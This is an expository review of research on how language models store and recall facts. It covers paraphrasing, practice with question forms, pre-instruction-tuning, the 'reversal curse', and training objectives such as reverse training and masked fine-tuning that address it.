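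Rewording is less dependable in pretrained models than the biography experiments suggest. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trained OLMo 2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and mainly when each training step used a small batch of text. With small batches, models trained only on the original documents began to overfit after about 20 exposures, and paraphrases delayed this. Large batches contained more unrelated text, which also prevented overfitting, so paraphrases added little.

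Lee and colleagues think this explains why rewording helped greatly in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which used small batches, but did harm in an experiment by Chang and colleagues, which used much larger batches. Explaining the same material in a new form, such as a blog post or a textbook chapter, still helped with large batches. In the test closest to real pretraining, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts was 40.3% with these new forms and 37.5% with paraphrases, a small gain compared with those in the biography experiments.

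Much larger models still have trouble extracting what they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that came before it. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When questioned without the article, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them if they answered without reasoning, and 11% to 12% if they used reasoning.

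These figures make the gap look larger than it would for a single ordinary question. A fact counted as stored if it passed either of two tests, but it counted as recalled only if it passed all four of the others, including two reversed questions. This affects the comparison between common and rare facts less, because the tests were the same for both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

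## Can a model learn how to be asked before it learns the facts?

A model that stores a fact but can't recall it may need practice with questions. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions with the biographies in their training data from the start, so the model learned facts and question forms at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what the practice contributed. Jang and colleagues separated the two by giving a model practice on other facts before teaching it the facts they would test.

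### Practice on a thousand other capitals

The experiment used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 of the pairs in five forms: "The capital of A is B", "Capital of A: B", "Name the capital of A: B", a question followed by its answer, and the same question and answer as a chat. Another copy trained on the same pairs written only as statements, with the same total amount of text.

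In the second stage, both copies trained on the same text, which stated the other 1,000 pairs only in the form "The capital of X is Y". Each copy saw each fact about eleven times. The researchers then tested 300 of the new capitals in eight forms and averaged the results over eight runs.

| Test | Practice with statements only | Practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
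| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies recalled the new capitals almost perfectly from the statement they had trained on, so the differences further down the table don't come from one copy having learned the facts better. The statement-only copy never answered the list form, "- Capital of X:", even after four times as many training steps on the facts.

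Practice helped little with "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any practised form, and it lowered accuracy on "The city that is the capital of X is". The list form was barely new, because it is a practised form with a hyphen in front. The 97.7% is therefore strong evidence that practice carries over to new facts, but weak evidence that it does so to new wordings.

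The practice facts didn't have to be true. When the researchers paired every practice country with another country's capital, the model later recalled 63.9% of the new capitals from the list form. It recalled 90.0% after practice with currencies instead of capitals. The wrong-answer practice used only the form "Capital of A: B", so its lower score may come from the lack of variety rather than the wrong answers.

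In another experiment, the researchers skipped the earlier practice, wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms and left the rest as statements. Recall of the rest from the list form rose from zero to 38.1%, and to 74.4% when they wrote 20% of the facts in the five forms. Paraphrasing is the usual remedy for this failure, but rewording 5% of the facts as other statements raised recall to only 0.3%.

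The effect also appeared in other small models. Without the practice, Llama 3.2 1B recalled 4.8% of the new capitals from the list form and Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled 60.3%. With it, both recalled 99.7%. Qwen had probably learned to handle such lists in pretraining, so it needed the practice much less.

### Changing the state before the answer

The last words of a request mattered most. When the researchers changed the list form to end in "is" instead of a colon, the statement-only copy's score rose from 0% to 94.8%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request made little difference. The researchers therefore studied the model's internal state at the last token before the answer.

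They recorded this state while the statement-only copy processed "The capital of X is", and inserted it while the same copy processed "- Capital of X:". Accuracy on the second prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size had no effect, and neither did swapping the state at the country's name.

A state recorded for a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one recorded for a question about a currency (94.6%), so the inserted state wasn't supplying the answer. The weights already contained the capital, but the list form had failed to elicit it.

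Part of this effect comes from the difference between "is" and a colon. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and swapping the state before the first layer amounts to replacing the colon with "is". At the fourth layer, even a state from "The weather today is", which names no country, raised accuracy to 73.4%. Two layers later, that state had almost no effect, while states from sentences that named a country still gave 70% to 78% accuracy. This shows that the useful part of the state at that layer included more than information about the last word.

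The researchers also intervened while teaching the statement-only copy the new facts. They used the same statements as before, but just before most of the answers they shifted the copy's state towards the one that another form would produce. They calculated these shifts from the practice facts and stopped applying them when training ended. The model then correctly answered "The capital of X:", a form whose state they hadn't used to calculate the shifts, 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% without shifts and 10.0% with random shifts of the same size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, random shifts raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2% and targeted shifts raised it to 99.3%, so some of the benefit in that model came from variation alone.

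Since the training text was the same each time, the model's internal state during learning must have caused the difference. It seems that training ties a fact to the state just before the answer, and that the model fails to recall the fact when a request produces a very different state. Practice with five forms makes the states that different forms produce more alike. In the practised copy, the statement and the list form produced similar states for the same country, while in the other copy the states became less similar in the later layers. The interventions show that changing the state is enough to produce the effect, but practice could also work in other ways.

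Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half the people. On questions about the other half, models trained on the biographies and questions together scored more than 38 percentage points higher than models trained on the biographies first, although both had stored the biographies. The researchers then compared the model's internal state just before a fact in the biography with its state just before the same fact as an answer. For occupations in the Llama model, the two states matched closely for 76% of people after mixed training and for 20% after training in sequence. This evidence is weaker than Jang and colleagues' interventions because the researchers didn't change the states, and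 they chose which part of each state to compare partly by how well it separated successes from failures.

### Questions before documents

The idea of practising first predates these experiments. Jiang and colleagues proposed it for real documents in 2024 and called it pre-instruction-tuning. Instruction-tuning means training a model on requests paired with good answers, and developers usually do it after training on documents. Jiang and colleagues did it before training on the new documents. Their practice set had 1,720 Wikipedia articles about films, with about five questions each. The model then trained on 256 new film articles without any questions about them. The table gives exact-match accuracy on questions about the new articles for two sizes of Llama 2.

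| Training order | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All articles, then practice questions (the usual order) | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then new articles | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions mixed with practice articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

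The last order closed 57% of the gap to the open-book score for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one, compared with 33% and 48% for the usual order. A variant that began with a round of questions alone raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%.

Training on questions alone helped the smaller model little. It also had to train on the articles that answered them, in the same stage. When it trained on the practice questions first and their articles afterwards, its accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to about 30%.

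Jiang and colleagues argue that a model should learn how people ask for facts before it learns to absorb them from documents. To test this, they fixed whether each article came before or after its questions within the practice stage. When they grouped all the repetitions of an item together, the model scored 38.2% with the questions first and 27.2% with them last. When they spread the repetitions over three passes through the data, it scored 45.9% with the questions first and 43.2% with them last. When repetitions are spread out, pairing questions with their articles seems to matter more than which comes first.

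They also ruled out the simpler explanation that the usual order does poorly because question training makes the model forget the new articles. Mixing those articles into the question training left the score at 30.2%.

The practice carried over to other subjects. After practising on articles about subjects such as the arts, economics and politics, the smaller model answered 36.9% of the film questions correctly, compared with 23.6% when it was trained on the same material in the usual order. On 93 similar questions that people had asked on Google, the version that practised first scored 29.0%, and the version trained in the usual order scored 21.5%.

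Another finding concerns how long to train on the documents. Jiang and colleagues tracked perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Perplexity equals 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty. Closed-book accuracy kept rising as perplexity approached 1, so a developer who stops training early to avoid overfitting would lose some of the facts. But low perplexity did not guarantee high accuracy, as the scores for the usual order show. Among the runs that reached minimum perplexity, those with more passes or a higher learning rate usually scored better, up to a point, but the model also forgot more of what it knew before.

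### Facts first, meaning afterwards

Practice can also come after the facts, at least when the facts are very simple. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. They wrote each fact as a name, a meaningless new token and the answer, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Every fact about mothers used the same token, but nothing in the text showed that the token stood for "mother".

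After 20 passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete these strings, but it answered only 36% of ordinary questions about the facts correctly. The researchers then trained it for one pass on 50 facts per relation in a single ordinary wording. Accuracy rose to 76% on ten wordings that the model had never trained on. With ten training wordings, accuracy reached 91%.

Even one example had a large effect. After the model had memorised 100 facts about authors, the researchers trained it on one of those facts, in one wording, for eight passes. It then correctly answered about 75% of questions in new wordings. Memorising the facts better also made them easier to use. With 50 examples in the second stage, accuracy on new wordings rose from 35% after three passes of memorisation to 98% after ten. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that answers improve as the document loss approaches its minimum.

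The scoring was generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a fairly long output. In one set of repeated runs, the model gave the right name 26% of the time when the researchers followed the person's name with unrelated small talk instead of a question. It answered 71% of real questions correctly, but some of those answers may not have depended on understanding the question.

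These results seem to contradict those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose model learned single biographies first and then gained little from training on questions. This may be because a biography lets the model predict a fact from the other facts around it, while in Wu and colleagues' strings only the name and the token come before the answer. When Wu and colleagues left out the token and trained on bare pairs of names, the later examples did not help with new wordings. When they replaced it with an ordinary sentence, the later training made answers to new wordings worse.

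### Question-and-answer pairs as training data

A more direct approach is to write the new facts themselves as questions and answers. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) compared this with other formats by fine-tuning nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. They first trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024. After 40 passes through the articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

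They then invented facts about real and fictional people, species and companies, and wrote about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in each of several formats. They kept only test questions that the model could answer five times out of five with the fact in its prompt. Training on question-and-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except those that required reasoning with the fact. It even beat training on Wikipedia-style passages when the test was to fill in a blank in such a passage. Training on the passages gave relatively low scores on all the tests, especially on direct questions.

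Models retained numbers less well than categories. After training on the fact that a legal defence campaign had received donations from 578 people, a model might give the number of donors as 912. Wrong answers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were usually not close. The difference between numbers and categories was largest after training on article-style passages, and the researchers had no convincing explanation for it. Categories may be easier to guess than exact counts. One of the sample passages gives more than a dozen figures about a single plant, from the length of its stems to the number of valleys where it grows, and a model could easily confuse them.

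Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion.

Zhao and colleagues' result shows that a question teaches a particular fact better than an article does, provided someone has written a question about it. It doesn't show that practice with some facts helps with others, because their training questions asked for the same facts as the test. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that writing a question for every fact isn't always necessary, because their practised model could answer requests about facts it had seen only as statements. The two studies are compatible, but Zhao and colleagues' supports writing questions about the facts to be taught, while Jang and colleagues' supports giving the model practice with other facts.

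### From single sentences to real documents

Practice with question forms has produced smaller gains on real documents than on invented capitals. In *Self-Tuning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) retested pre-instruction-tuning on the opening paragraphs of new Wikipedia articles and on news reports, alongside a more elaborate method of their own. In their method, the model also practised on program-generated exercises based on the practice documents, such as filling in blanks, choosing a title or writing out the text from its title. It then kept reviewing the practice questions while it learned the new documents. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly.

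| Model and new documents | Usual order | Pre-instruction-tuning | Self-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 5.1% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, mixed subjects | 5.7% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, news | 13.4% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 13.9% | 23.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2 7B, biographies | 9.4% | 9.5% | 28.5% |

Pre-instruction-tuning roughly doubled the score in the best case and made almost no difference for Qwen2. When Llama 2 practised on biographies and then learned about films, the score rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. Jiang and colleagues found a much larger gain across subjects, perhaps because their practice articles covered many subjects instead of one.

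On biographies, Self-Tuning scored 37.3% closed-book on a lenient measure of accuracy, compared with 55.2% for Llama 2 open-book. Their exact-match scores were almost equal, at 31.5% and 31.8%, but exact matching penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

One reason for the smaller gains is that sentences in documents often leave out what a question will mention. Jang and colleagues' statements always give the country and the word "capital" just before the answer, so the training and test clues match. Jiang and colleagues cite the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" from an article about the film *Oppenheimer*. The sentence doesn't name the film, so the model has to link Lame to a title from much earlier in the article. A model can't learn to make that link by practising only the wording of questions. It might learn to do so from whole documents and their questions,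 which could explain why Jiang and colleagues' smaller model needed both.

Short synthetic facts are therefore useful for isolating one cause of failure, but a poor guide to how much practice will help with a real document. Tests that use them may also exaggerate how much practice recent models need. Pythia learned mostly from plain text, while newer models have usually seen many questions, lists and chats before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5's score of 60.3% on the list form without practice is a sign of this earlier exposure. But a model must need more than familiarity with question forms, because Qwen2 still answered fewer than 10% of the questions about new biographies after training in the usual order.

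Some recent methods still train on documents before questions. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to continue documents and to reconstruct them from summaries, then trained them on questions. They then merged the models' weights with those of the original model to restore general abilities. On new questions about the documents, this method scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher than training on the questions alone. For Qwen3-4B on one collection, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 50.5%, though longer training on the questions alone also raised accuracy there by more than four points. The training questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the models didn't have to apply what they had practised to a new set of documents.

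## Why does training on "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

Training on question forms can help a model recall a stored fact about a subject, such as a country's capital. But models that can handle many other rewordings fail when given the capital and asked for the country. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 how complete this failure can be.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

The researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. Thirty of the resulting facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and tested it on wordings it had not been trained on. The table shows the accuracy of the largest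 version, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% partly reflects strict scoring, since the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.

A model might learn something about the reverse direction without getting any answers right. To test for this, the researchers trained models on the name-first facts, gave them descriptions, and compared how likely they were to produce the correct name and a random one from the dataset. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

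Berglund and colleagues could not find a training setup in which models trained on "A is B" learned "B is A". They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and ran a similar search on Llama-1 7B. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 paraphrases of each fact. They also tried prompt tuning, which trains a short string of input values and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The training data included a separate group of facts stated in both orders, from which the model could have learned that such statements are reversible. Lampinen and colleagues' later experiment with reversed relations suggests that more examples of this kind might not have helped.

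Rewriting the facts as instructions did not help either. Some Llama-1 models trained on instructions to answer a question, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?", with an answer such as "Charlotte's Web". Others trained on instructions that gave the answer before the question that should prompt it. The training data also included the question followed by its answer for 1,000 of the 1,100 instructions. On the other 100 questions, the models scored above 80% when the instruction gave the question first and below 7% when it gave the answer first.

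In the best-known test, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then asked it to name a child of each of the 1,573 parents it had identified. It named the celebrity for only 33% of them, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. The two percentages have different bases because the second test included only parents GPT-4 had already named.

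The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the celebrity experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on. The researchers suspect that few sentences in its training data mention the parent before the celebrity, but they couldn't check. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation.

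### Looking up a person from the facts

Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models trained from scratch. In Part 3.2 of their series, they reused the 100,000 invented biographies and asked the models to identify a person from one or more facts. The questions ranged from the hardest, which gave only a birth date, to the easiest, which gave all six facts about someone and asked only for the first name.

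Accuracy on even the easiest reversed questions was close to zero. Training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person did not help, although it had made ordinary questions easy. Mixing reversed questions about half the people into the training data from the start did not help either. Larger models trained on many more biographies also failed.

Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the facts before the person's name first appeared. Starting every sentence with the full name did not help, even though the name then also came after facts in earlier sentences. The model could predict these later mentions by copying the name from the first sentence, which is probably why it did not learn to find the name from the facts.

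The order of whole sentences matters as well. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with that number. This works because online Bibles print numbers both before and after verses. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for the same reason.

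### Why multiple-choice questions can hide the failure

As described earlier, Llama 3 8B could choose the right names even though it could rarely produce them, which seems to contradict these results. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models they tested. The models chose the right name 65% to 78% of the time after training on name-first facts, but did only about as well as guessing after training on description-first facts.

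Models can answer the reversed question when it is multiple choice, probably because the options supply the names. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can start from each name, recall its description and match it to the question. This uses the fact in the direction it was trained, so a right choice doesn't show that the model has learned the reverse.

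The explanation also accounts for the failure on description-first facts, if models start from the names even when this doesn't help. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models made a name the subject of that fact at least 70% of the time, and usually over 90%. In one example, Llama 2 13B had trained on a description-first sentence about Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. It had learned to get from the description to Hawthorne, but it started from a name in the options and attached the description to that name.

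Further training did not remove this tendency. Extending training from 3 to 20 passes left the scores near chance. Adding other invented celebrities and multiple-choice questions about them improved answers about those celebrities but not about the original ones. A document that gives each fact in only one order may therefore be unsuitable for some uses, whichever order it follows. Name-first facts suit multiple-choice questions and questions about a named person, while description-first facts suit open questions that ask for the name.

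### What the loss rewards

Call the lighthouse designer Dora Pellick A and Port Hallam B. If we ignore the words between them, the loss on "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam" has two parts:

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

The model first predicts A, "Dora Pellick", from the preceding text, before B, "Port Hallam", has appeared. It then reads A and predicts B. Training adjusts the weights so that the internal state the model computes from "Dora Pellick" leads to "Port Hallam". The loss does not depend on p(A | B), the probability of Dora Pellick given Port Hallam, so nothing directly rewards the model for raising it.

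The sentence still contains enough information to work out the reverse. By Bayes' rule,

p(A | B) = p(A) × p(B | A) / p(B)

A model could use this rule by checking how strongly each name it knows predicts "Port Hallam". But when it answers directly, it predicts the next word from "Port Hallam", using associations that the training sentence did little to change. A multiple-choice question makes the search easy because the model has only four names to check.

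Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which an update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help with questions the model might face later, but the update depends only on the current prediction. A commenter on their post about the paper compares the result to a lookup table that maps the input A to the output B, where mapping B to A would require a separate entry.

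Berglund and colleagues also cite evidence from ordinary pretraining. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts affect the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When they prompted a model with A and measured the probability of B, texts in which A came first had far more influence than texts in which B came first. The same was true of translation from English to Mandarin.

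Left-to-right prediction may not be the only cause. Diffusion language models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they can also fail at reversals.

### A worked example with two couples

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Given a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", the model scores each possible answer. Its weights form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each answer, and it computes the scores by adding the rows for the name and the relation. The researchers define "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so for a question about a wife the model subtracts the "husband"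 row from the name's row. This idealises what a model might learn about inverse relations in pretraining.

Solving their equations for two couples gives the following weights after training on the husbands alone. Only the ratios matter, so the weights are scaled to whole numbers.

| Input | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 7 | −5 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | −5 | 7 |
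| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| husband | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The forward block, which stores the marriages, consists of the four weights in the rows for Alice and Carol and the columns for Bob and Dan. When asked who Alice's husband is, the model adds the "Alice" and "husband" rows, giving Bob a score of 9 and everyone else −3.

The reverse block, in the rows for Bob and Dan and the columns for Alice and Carol, contains only zeros. To answer who Bob's wife is, the model subtracts the "husband" row from Bob's row of zeros. Alice and Carol both score 2, while Bob and Dan score −2. These scores narrow the answer to the two wives but don't distinguish between them.

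Other matrices also fit the training facts, including some with a correct reverse block. But under the paper's assumptions, training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the facts by a given margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns that make up a matrix. Entries in the reverse block that distinguished Alice from Carol would increase this sum without improving any answer the model trained on, so training leaves the block at zero.

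Ma and colleagues then add statements that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these statements an identity bridge. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change the solution. The new weights, rounded and on a different scale, are:

| Input | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Carol | 0 | 7 | −7 | 0 |
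| Bob | −1 | −4 | 6 | −1 |
| Dan | −4 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| husband | −7 | −7 | 7 | 7 |

Subtracting the "husband" row from Bob's row now gives Alice 6, Carol 3, Bob −1 and Dan −8, so the model answers correctly. The training data requires links from Alice to herself, from Alice to Bob and from Bob to himself. The simplest pattern that includes these three links connects each member of the couple to both members, which adds a link from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm favours simple patterns, so the solution includes part of that extra link.

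When the researchers trained a one-layer model on ten couples, its weights took the form they had predicted. The model learned none of the reversals from the forward facts alone, but all of them with the identity bridge.

### The identity bridge in a real language model

Ma and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples. The simple identity statements failed completely here. A more elaborate version worked better, with three kinds of training example for each couple:

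- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model never trained on a sentence that named Alice as Bob's wife. When asked for Bob's wife, it answered correctly almost 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on the forward facts alone. Guessing among 100 wives would score 1%, so the model had learned something about the individual couples. The result was similar for parents and children.

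The method is sensitive to details that should not affect a general ability to reverse facts. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number, but about 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". Accuracy also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. It was 12% with weight decay set to 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The model also learned a shortcut from "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice": repeating the name in the question. Early in training, it nearly always answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

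The researchers describe the recipe as low-cost, but anyone who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for every couple could just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice". The result is more useful as evidence about why models fail to reverse facts. It shows that left-to-right training doesn't make reversal impossible, and that training on forward facts alone creates little pressure for the model to learn it.

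### Does "B is A" follow from "A is B"?

Some readers of the 2023 paper thought the models were right not to treat every "A is B" statement as reversible. One commented on a Language Log post about the paper that "Socrates is a man" doesn't mean that man is the same thing as Socrates. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that swapping A and B does not always give a valid statement. A fair test uses the inverse relation, such as "wife" for "husband". A model that swapped the two terms in every sentence would make a different mistake, which the 2026 paper calls over-reversal.

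This objection doesn't explain the results on invented celebrities. "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" refers to one person, so a sentence identifying that person is reversible. GPT-3 also reversed nearly all of these facts when they were in its prompt, which shows it could interpret them correctly. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found in a controlled experiment that misunderstanding inverse relations did not cause the models' failures. When the training data contained both orders, their accuracy was nearly the same in each direction.

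Another objection is that a model might have inferred that B is A but still give the statement a low probability, because language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true. Berglund and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule this out. But people who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well, so a model that predicts text well should give the reversed statement at least a slightly higher probability after seeing the original. Their comparison with random names showed no such increase.

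The objection is stronger for real parents and children. People write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and a parent may have several children. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten attempts partly because it might name a celebrity's sibling instead. Even a model that predicted text perfectly could be worse at naming a child given the parent than a parent given the child.

### Reversed questions in recent models

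The gap is much smaller in recent models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues compared direct and reversed questions about facts that each model had stored. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. Reasoning helped GPT-5 more with reversed questions, reducing its gap from nine percentage points to two.

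In multiple-choice tests, no model did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling the answer. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the models may instead start from each option and recall the fact in its original direction. Reasoning may help in a similar way if the model generates possible answers and checks each one.

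Newer models may have smaller gaps because they saw the facts in both orders during training, not because they can reverse a fact seen in only one. Wikipedia's facts often appear elsewhere on the web in different wordings. A co-author of the 2023 paper gave this as a reason to expect the reversal curse to matter little in practice. Such repetition is less likely to help a model that learns from a company's own manual or a single new report, where a fact may appear only once. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the exception in Calderon and colleagues' tests, failed reversed questions after ordinary fine-tuning by Chaudhry and colleagues.

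## Do other training objectives fix the reversal failure?

Ma and colleagues kept next-word prediction and added sentences to the training data. Other researchers kept the same facts and changed what the model has to predict. The table shows five ways to train on the sentence "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam", with an example of what the model must predict in each.

| Training objective | What the model reads | What it must predict |
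|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at | Port Hallam |
| Reverse training | Port Hallam at lighthouse the designed | Dora Pellick |
| Masked prediction | ____ designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam | Dora Pellick |
| Masked fine-tuning | ____ designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam (followed by the full sentence) | Every word of the full sentence |
| Input corruption | Dora Pellick banana the lighthouse at | Port Hallam |

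Reverse training and both masked methods require the model to produce "Dora Pellick" after reading "Port Hallam". Input corruption does not, because the model still predicts each word only from the words before it. Input corruption is instead meant to make stored facts easier to extract with ordinary questions.

### Reversed text with names kept intact

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. Reversing the order of all the words would turn "Dora Pellick" into "Pellick Dora", so they used a program to find names and keep their words in order. In another version, they cut the text into random chunks and reversed only the order of the chunks.

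The first test used invented pairs whose names were strings of code words. Ordinary training scored 0% on reversals. Reversing the order of all the words in the training text raised this to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text but keeping each name intact scored 100% at every name length.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented celebrities like those in the original experiments.

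| Fine-tuning | Name from description, after name-first training | Description from name, after description-first training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact didn't help with descriptions, probably because the words of each description were still in reverse order. Chunks of up to 25 tokens could keep much of a description together. The method therefore works best when the reversed text preserves the kind of phrase a question asks for.

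On the invented biographies, a model trained on reversed text with names kept intact could identify 99.0% of people from all six facts, but none from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the facts, so the model can predict it from a combination of them. The same shortcut made employers hard to extract from ordinary biographies.

Golovneva and colleagues also used reversed text in pretraining. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and another on two trillion tokens in the normal direction only, which took the same amount of computation. With ten attempts per question, the model trained in both directions named a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the other model. On nine standard benchmarks, it averaged 47.6%, about the same as a model trained normally on one trillion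 tokens (47.5%) but lower than the model trained on two trillion (49.4%). Reversed text did not harm general ability, but using the extra computation on new text improved it more.

### A copy with blanks before the full text

An ordinary language model can use only earlier tokens to predict each token. BERT, an older kind of model, fills in blanks using the words on both sides, but it isn't designed to write long answers. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, adapted fill-in-the-blank training for ordinary models. They blanked out between 5% and 95% of a text's tokens, put this copy in the prompt and trained the model to write out the full text. The blanks changed with every pass through the data. When the model has to write "Dora Pellick", the copy in its prompt may already show "Port Hallam", even if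 that name comes later in the text.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Scores are the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reversed | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 28.2 |
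| Ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 96.2 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Reverse training | 18.0 | 1.1 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| Masked fine-tuning | 97.1 | 59.8 | 98.0 | 93.0 |

Masked fine-tuning reached these scores without paraphrases. Paraphrases that changed the order of the information raised the ordinary model's score on reversed Wikipedia questions to 62.8, well below the 93.0 reached with masked fine-tuning.

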